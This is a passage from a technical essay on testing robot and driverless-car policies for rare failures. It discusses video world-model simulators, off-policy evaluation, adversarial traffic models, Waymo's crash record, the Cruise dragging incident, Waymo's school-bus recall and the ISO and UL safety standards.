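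*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison. The team adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The robot's policies had learned from human demonstrations. In familiar scenes, the adapted Veo 2 ranked eight policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The team then tested the best policy after changing the background, adding a small or large toy, or replacing the object to be moved. The model correctly predicted that a new object would reduce performance the most.

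Three studies from 2026 also report close agreement. *PlayWorld* trained its video model on a robot's unsupervised play. *ProWorld* predicts the robot's joint and gripper state as well as the images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* fed its model each policy's recorded actions, so the policies never had to respond to the generated images.

| Study | Comparison with real robots | Pearson correlation | Ranking |
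|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics Team | One policy under four kinds of change | 0.86 | MMRV 0.06 |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real runs per policy | 0.88 | Not given as a number |
| *ProWorld* | Three policies on four tasks | 0.95 | Rank correlation 0.94 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Six policies in 90 matched sessions | 0.98 | MMRV 0.002 |

Simulated tests have generally reproduced the ranking of policies better than their absolute success rates. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), which reconstructs real scenes inside a physics simulator, simulated success rates rose and fell with real ones during training, even where the rates differed. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both video models made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real runs of each policy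 on each task.

A high correlation between simulated and real success rates is also easier to get when the policies are very different. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the Pearson correlation becomes unstable when the policies' real success rates are similar. Two policies that fail once in 100 and once in 10,000 runs have success rates of 99% and 99.99%, so a model that can distinguish a 30% success rate from an 80% one may not help in choosing between these two policies.

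### Are the failures themselves right?

Video models often show a robot succeeding when it should fail, probably because most of their training videos show successes. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the generated video shows a clean lift. *ProWorld* reduced such errors by adding failed attempts from a simulator to the training data. But training on failures can overcorrect. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh failures cut the model's overestimation of success by 12.4 percentage points, but it lowered the predictions for successful actions as well as failing ones.

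Zhang and colleagues tested most directly whether video models reproduce the ways policies fail. They ran the same policies in seven video models and an ordinary simulator, and compared where and why each run failed. The model that best predicted differences in success rate between policies had a correlation with the simulator of 0.60 for success but only 0.05 for the stage at which the policies failed. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave correlations of 0.94 and 0.90, so chance explains little of the gap. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed when placing a block in 16%. In one video model, these rates were 6% and 46%, so a developer relying on it would work on placing when the policy's main problem was grasping.

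The models also missed sudden drops in reliability. When a bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, one policy's success rate in the simulator fell from 100% to zero. Four video models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across 60 such pairs of conditions, 95% of the models' predictions understated the size of the change.

Zhang and colleagues also tested four policies for each of two tasks on a real G1 humanoid robot. For sweeping up rubbish, the model that best matched where the policies failed had a correlation of 0.47, but its correlation for collecting clothes was only 0.05. The policies succeeded between 28% and 78% of the time on the real robot, so these failures were common.

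None of this evidence shows that a video model can estimate a rare failure rate. The comparisons with reported sample sizes used 5 to 90 real runs per policy in each setting, far too few to expect a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Validating such a prediction directly would require tens of thousands of runs on the real robot, which is the work the model was meant to replace.

The evidence for video models is stronger when they are used to find particular failures. The Gemini Robotics Team edited hazards into images of a robot's workspace and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one generated video, the robot reached for a red block and touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The team rebuilt these scenes with props and saw the same behaviours on the real robot. Finding no unsafe behaviour in the videos would have been much weaker evidence, because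 each run lasted only eight seconds and the model still made errors when simulating contact, in one case making a new object appear from nowhere.

### Evaluation from logged data

Testers can also estimate how a new policy would do from records of an older one, without running the robot at all. This is called off-policy evaluation. The simplest version uses importance weights, but here they correct for the choice of actions. Each logged run gets the weight

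w = product over all steps of [new policy's probability of the action / old policy's probability of the action]

The average of the weighted returns estimates the new policy's expected return. For this estimate to be unbiased in general, the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take.

Suppose the delivery robot's old policy always reverses at the top of the stairs, and the new one rolls forward. The logs contain no run in which the robot rolled forward there, so reweighting them cannot reveal the fall. The estimate would look normal but leave out the failure, as with the people stepping out of the lift. The same would happen if the old policy had a tiny chance of rolling forward but never did so in the logs.

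The variance of these estimates tends to become unacceptably high as runs get longer (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025, *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*). If the new policy always turns left at ten junctions where the old one turned left half the time, only 1 in 1,024 logged runs matches the new policy at all ten, and each of those runs gets a weight of 1,024.

Other methods train a network on the logs to predict the new policy's return from any state. If the robot never went to the top of the stairs, the network's prediction for that state is an extrapolation from places such as the corridor, and more logs from the corridor will not make it reliable.

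Deshmukh and colleagues propose training policies to be easier to evaluate. A predictor sees how the policy does from a few chosen starting states and estimates its return from others. Training then maximises the average of

V(s) − β (V(s) − V̂(s))²

where V(s) is the expected return from starting state s, V̂(s) is the prediction, and β sets how much predictability matters. With a fixed predictor, raising β lowers both the prediction error and the policy's return, so they train the predictor alongside the policy to soften this trade-off. The average still weights each starting state by how often it occurs in deployment. In addition, the real value of V(s) comes from sampled runs, so a failure that never occurs during training has no effect on the result.

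### Collecting data without taking extra risks

If the logs contain no visits to a dangerous state, the tester can collect new data with a policy designed for that purpose. The most informative data-collecting policy may also be the most dangerous one. In *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024) therefore look for the policy that gives the most precise estimate while keeping

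expected safety cost ≤ (1 + ε) × expected safety cost of the policy under test

At ε = 0, collecting the data is on average no more dangerous than running the tested policy. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased and is at least as precise as one from ordinary testing.

The limit can make testing take many more trials. Suppose a robot arm grips an object normally in 99% of trials, earning 1 point at no safety cost. In the other 1%, it grips too fast, breaks the object and loses 100 points, at a safety cost of 1. The most precise estimate of return would come from making the arm grip too fast in about half of the trials. At ε = 0, the limit allows this in only 1%, so the best permitted plan is ordinary testing. Seeing 100 fast grips then takes about 10,000 trials instead of 200. Setting ε = 1 doubles the permitted safety cost, but seeing 100 fast grips still takes about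 5,000 trials.

The method helps most when the actions that matter for the estimate are safe. In experiments, Chen and colleagues achieved greater precision and lower cost than ordinary testing at ε = 0. But their goal is to estimate return precisely, which does not always require data about harm. In the one-step version, the data-collecting policy can skip any action that earns exactly zero reward, because that action adds nothing to the return. If it skips an action that sometimes injures someone, the estimate of return will still be correct, but the data will contain nothing about the injuries.

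The limit also depends on knowing the safety cost of each action in advance. Chen and colleagues estimate such costs from earlier data, but the estimates are weakest in states the robot has seldom visited. Testers who avoid danger learn least about dangerous states, and they may enter those states by accident if they trust a poor estimate. They can try the worst cases in simulation, then repeat a few on hardware at low speed, with soft props in place of people. Slowing the robot down makes the test safer but may also prevent the failure they want to observe.

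### Getting the most from a few trials

With only a few dozen trials, the choice of starting conditions can affect the result as much as the policy does. A tester should therefore fix these conditions in advance, report them, and use the same ones for every policy. The Gemini Robotics Team used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some with instructions that were misspelt or in another language. The success rate applies to those combinations, not to kitchens or workshops in general.

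After searching for weak spots, testers also need to run new trials to check that the results weren't due to chance. Zhang and colleagues ran a policy ten times under each of many neighbouring conditions and selected pairs whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. If the true rate is 50% under both conditions, a gap that large occurs by chance about 26% of the time. They therefore kept the list of pairs fixed and measured each success rate again with ten new runs.

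A grader who knows which policy is new may give it the benefit of the doubt, and blind scoring guards against this. In *DreamTrue* (2026), graders watched generated videos without knowing which model or policy had produced each one. Each grader saw the videos in a different random order, and the majority decided whether a run had succeeded. The same procedure works for videos of real robots. With real robots, the person who resets the scene could also favour one policy by placing objects more conveniently, so it is better to arrange the scene first and then choose the policy at random.

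Testers who want to stop early need to choose a stopping rule before the first trial, such as the sequential test by Snyder and colleagues. They also need confidence intervals that suit small samples. The usual formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives −0.6% to 12.6% for 3 failures in 50 trials, although a failure rate cannot be negative. *DreamTrue* uses Wilson intervals for its defect rates. A Wilson interval contains the possible true rates that are compatible with the result, with the standard error calculated separately for each rate. For 3 failures in 50 trials, it runs from 2.1% to 16.2%.

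Scoring errors also make rare failures hard to measure. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models judge whether each video showed a success. The models agreed on about 90% of the videos, and people who checked a sample of those disagreed with about 3% of the labels. If graders mark 3% of successes as failures, a robot that fails once in 1,000 runs will appear to fail about 30 times as often as it does. Rewatching every apparent failure can remove these false alarms, but finding the real failures that graders marked as successes would mean rewatching all the other runs too.

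## Why is it hard to test road vehicles in rare situations?

Road vehicles are hard to test in rare situations because other road users react to the car, and testers know least about how people behave just before a crash. Testers also cannot create dangerous situations on public roads, and developers usually change the software before a fleet has driven far enough to show how often one version fails. Driverless fleets have now covered enough miles to show a low average rate of injury crashes. But in two well-documented cases, a fleet with a good average record behaved dangerously in an uncommon situation.

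### Traffic that reacts

The simplest simulated road test replays a recording of real traffic with the new software in place of the original driver. This works only as long as the software drives much as the original driver did. If it brakes where the original driver kept going, the car behind follows its recorded path and hits it, although a real driver would probably have slowed down. A replay can also miss a danger. A pedestrian who waited at the kerb because the original car was approaching fast will still wait in the replay when the software drives more slowly, even though a real pedestrian might then step out in front of the car.

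Testers therefore replace the recorded road users with models that respond to the car. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, started from a widely used formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets how a driver follows the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a the driver's maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how gently the driver approaches the desired speed. The desired gap s* grows with the driver's speed and closing speed. Suppose a driver is travelling at a desired speed of 15 m/s and closing in on the vehicle ahead at 5 m/s. With a plausible maximum acceleration of 1 m/s², comfortable braking of 2 m/s², a headway of 1.5 seconds and a minimum gap of 2 metres, s*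 is about 51 metres. If the actual gap is 25 metres, the driver brakes at about 4.2 m/s².

The formula that controls the simulated drivers has no term for distraction, such as looking at a phone. Each driver responds at once to the vehicle ahead, so the tests include no distracted drivers unless someone adds them.

### Where traffic models are weakest

Researchers fit such models to recordings of real traffic, which they have to clean first. Hao and colleagues removed clips in which a vehicle accelerated or braked at more than 8 m/s² or came within 0.1 metres of the vehicle ahead, and smoothed the rest. They then chose the settings that best reproduced the distance to the vehicle ahead over each clip. Such filtering is reasonable because tracking errors often produce impossible movements, but it can also remove real emergencies, since a car braking as hard as it can on a dry road may exceed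 8 m/s². An average fitting error also gives little weight to a brief emergency, for the same reason that average return gives little weight to a rare state.

Cleaning the recordings matters less if they never contained any emergencies. If drivers do something dangerous once in a million miles on average, there is a 99% chance that 10,000 miles of recordings contain no example of it.

Liu and Feng point out that a driving system that overestimates how often other people behave dangerously becomes too cautious to be useful, while one that underestimates this fails unexpectedly. Even a small error can matter. Suppose drivers cut in dangerously in 5 out of a million encounters, and a model of driver behaviour puts this at 1 in a million. The model is wrong by only 0.0004 percentage points, but a tester who uses it will underestimate crashes from this manoeuvre by a factor of five. Importance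 weights taken from the same model carry the same error.

One remedy is to model why people drive badly. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) assumes that a driver who cuts in cares about distance, time to collision and progress. Each of these has a rationality parameter λ, and the probability of an action grows with exp(λu), where u is the action's score from −1 to 1. With λ = 2, the best action is about 55 times as likely as the worst, and λ = −2 reverses this ratio. The signs of the three parameters give eight types of driver, including one who cuts in fast and close, with a short time to collision.

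Searching over these driver types needed roughly 10,000 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to estimate a rare event's probability, and it also identified which kind of driver causes the event. But the estimate still depends on a formula for how quickly probability falls as a manoeuvre becomes more dangerous, and few recordings of dangerous manoeuvres exist to check that formula against.

Another remedy is to train simulated drivers to cause crashes. Hao and colleagues warn that rewarding only crashes produces ones that make little sense on a road, such as two cars reversing into each other. They therefore added a reward for resembling human driving, using a second network trained to imitate recorded drivers. This should make the crashes more believable, but the second network learned mostly from uneventful driving, so its estimate of what a person might do in an emergency is also an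 extrapolation.

### What simulation, test tracks and public roads can show

A simulator can run two versions of the software through the same dangerous situation and show why one fails. But, as with Torc's truck planner, any failure rate it gives holds only for the assumed traffic and sensors.

A closed track adds real brakes, tyres and road surfaces, and it also tests the sensors if the obstacles are physical. A tester can pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van at a chosen moment. But the dummy does not look up, hesitate or run back as a child might, and each run takes minutes to set up. The Michigan track tests added simulated traffic that reacted to the car, but this left out the car's own sensors.

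On public roads, a car is tested among real people, who behave as they actually do around it. Of the three settings, public roads are the only one where the failure rate doesn't depend on a traffic model, and the one most likely to reveal a hazard nobody had imagined. But the tester has to wait for rare situations to occur, and someone may be hurt when one does.

### Waymo's record on public roads

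The largest public record comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
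|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These are crashes in which a Waymo car was involved, whoever was at fault. The results vary a good deal by type of crash.

| Type of crash with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
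| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Follow-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo's researchers have also published comparisons with human drivers in peer-reviewed journals. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles. They found 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer junction crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%).

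The newer data imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the counts are about 3 and 58, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. I find it hard to explain differences this large by chance.

Estimates for rarer outcomes are much less certain. Waymo cars were in 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected, which is consistent with anything from a 68% reduction to a 31% increase. When counts are small, a few more crashes can also change the estimate noticeably. Waymo's previous release, which ended in March 2026, included one side-by-side crash with an airbag deployment, and the estimated reduction was 95%. Three months later the total was three, and the estimated reduction was 87%.

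Deaths are too rare to judge separately, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and it would give little evidence of how much better they are.

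### Which human drivers to compare with

The benchmark matters because nobody observed human drivers making the same journeys. To calculate it, Waymo starts with police reports from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and the reduction from 82% to about 74%, but the main conclusion would still hold. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages.

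Testers can also confuse the number of crashes with the number of crashed vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company's crash rate counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The IIHS counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police, which were 22% of the 736 crashes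 that operators of automated vehicles had reported. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports a 90% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes over different periods, but a single headline percentage does not show this variation.

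Critics also object to the comparison group. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the argument that average human drivers include distracted people in old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are now. That is a reasonable aim, but a city choosing between robotaxis and new cars with good driver assistance would need a different benchmark.

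In the same article, Phil Koopman, a specialist in vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. A dashboard of crashes also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happened not to cause a crash.

### One record, many versions

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. Waymo added 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 3.9 million a week. A version that stays on the road for 11 weeks at that pace covers about 43 million miles. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance is about 0.5. If an update made such crashes four times as frequent, the expected number would still be only two, so Waymo would probably replace the version before there were enough crashes to clearly reveal the problem. Waymo could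 detect the fault earlier from minor crashes, but only if it causes those too.

Waymo has not fully described how it trained the software in these cars. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), its researchers trained a driving policy partly by copying human drivers and partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, which reduced failures in the hardest situations. The company's later descriptions of its driving system also mention reinforcement learning in simulation and a separate check on the car's planned path, but not how much each part contributes. The record therefore reflects the whole service, including its hand-designed features and remote staff, and provides little evidence about reinforcement learning alone. The argument about rare states still applies to such a mixture.

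### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's averages had looked good until then. After its first million driverless miles, the company reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers would have had in a similar environment. By October 2023 its cars had driven about 5 million driverless miles.

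In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise explained in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car moved out of traffic instead of staying still. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that one of the car's cameras captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

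Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet had a 61% to 95% chance of driving 5 million miles without one, so the good average was compatible with the fault.

I think Cruise had foreseen the parts of this situation but apparently had not tested them in combination. It had foreseen that collisions would happen and that the right response would depend on the type of collision. It had also designed its cars to pull over so that damaged ones would not block traffic. The public documents do not show that anyone had tested what the car would do with a person underneath it.

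Many simulated tests, including the adaptive stress tests of the truck planner, would have missed the Cruise failure anyway, because they end at the first collision. To find it, a tester would have had to keep the simulation running after the collision and model a person trapped under a car.

The consequences for Cruise came partly from how it reported the collision. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresented information. In 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, over crash reports that had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December. The reporting failure also matters for testing, because the accuracy of a fleet's record depends on its incident reports.

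### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began to stop for buses and then drive past them. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The feature had not caused this with the old predictions.

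Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *ODI Resume* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month while studying a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

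The school-bus fault caused no collisions, so it added nothing to the crash figures above, but it was still dangerous. Michigan Public (2025) quotes a letter in which the Austin school district described a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road." The district counted 19 violations. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, though some cars did not get the fix until 17 November. NHTSA's Tanya Topka, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), asked the company whether it would keep its cars off the road at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested.

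The violations continued after every car had the fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up children. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

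A test of the driving software alone could not have found this failure, since the software stopped the car and sent a sensible question to a remote worker. The tester would also have needed to measure how often remote workers give wrong answers about school buses, and to determine whether the car should accept an answer that conflicts with its camera data.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied, in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. Neither statement gives a failure rate. The fleet was growing and schools were watching for Waymo cars, so the number of reports could have risen even if each encounter had become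 safer. A car can also pass a bus without getting a citation, and schools were closed for part of the time since March.

The missing figure is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drives past. The same figure for human drivers would be a useful comparison. Human drivers may not do better, since five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were not Waymo's.

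Waymo had foreseen encounters with stopped school buses, since it had designed features for them. The public record doesn't show which tests Waymo ran on the August release, so we can't tell whether it never tested for the fault or tested and missed it. The November fix is a clearer case of testing and misjudgement. Waymo reports that it validated the fix before installing it, but its cars kept passing stopped school buses, at least once for a different reason.

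In both companies' failures, a feature that helps in common situations made a car move in a rare situation where it needed to stay still. Cruise's car moved to get out of the way of traffic, and Waymo's cars moved to get out of the way of a bus. A developer could look for more such conflicts by listing every condition that makes the car start moving and testing each one in situations where the car must stay still.

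### Standards and scenario catalogues

Three standards deal with parts of this problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its sensors are not good enough for the situation. Both cases above fit this description. The standard divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Under the standard, developers should test and reduce the known hazards, and search for unknown ones through methods such as varied simulation and long road trials, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard doesn't offer a way to prove that no unknown hazards remain.

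ISO 34502, also from 2022, describes how to build a catalogue of test scenarios. It groups the causes of danger into problems with perception, other traffic and vehicle control. Traffic scenarios combine the shape of the road, the car's manoeuvre and the movements of the vehicles around it, such as a cut-in from the left during a lane change. Testers vary the speeds and distances within a foreseeable range and check whether the car avoids the collisions that a competent, careful human driver would avoid.

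A tester can therefore report coverage simply as the share of the catalogue that the car has passed. But the foreseeable ranges come largely from traffic data, which are less reliable for rare, extreme values, so the ranges are less reliable there too. Another limitation is that the standard applies to limited-access highways, where a car should not meet school buses or pedestrians at a crossing.

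UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, instead requires the developer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard provides long lists of hazards, which the developer has to address or explain why they do not apply. It also requires monitoring after release to check whether the assumptions in the argument hold. Monitoring proved useful at Waymo, where engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault within weeks by investigating a rise in one kind of event.

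The main objection to such catalogues is that they contain only scenarios someone thought of. A car can pass every one and still fail in a situation nobody wrote down. Defenders can reply that catalogues grow as fleets report new incidents, and that combining simple elements produces situations nobody had pictured. Both replies have some merit. Testers could create the Cruise case, for example, by combining "collision" and "person on the ground" from a catalogue and continuing the test past the impact. But there are soon too many combinations to test, so someone still has to decide which ones matter.

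A developer could also count how often the fleet encounters a situation outside the catalogue, and use the Good-Turing estimate to judge how much the catalogue is still missing. This would help with situations that look new, but it would not have helped in Austin, where the catalogue entry would have been "stopped school bus" both before and after the August release.
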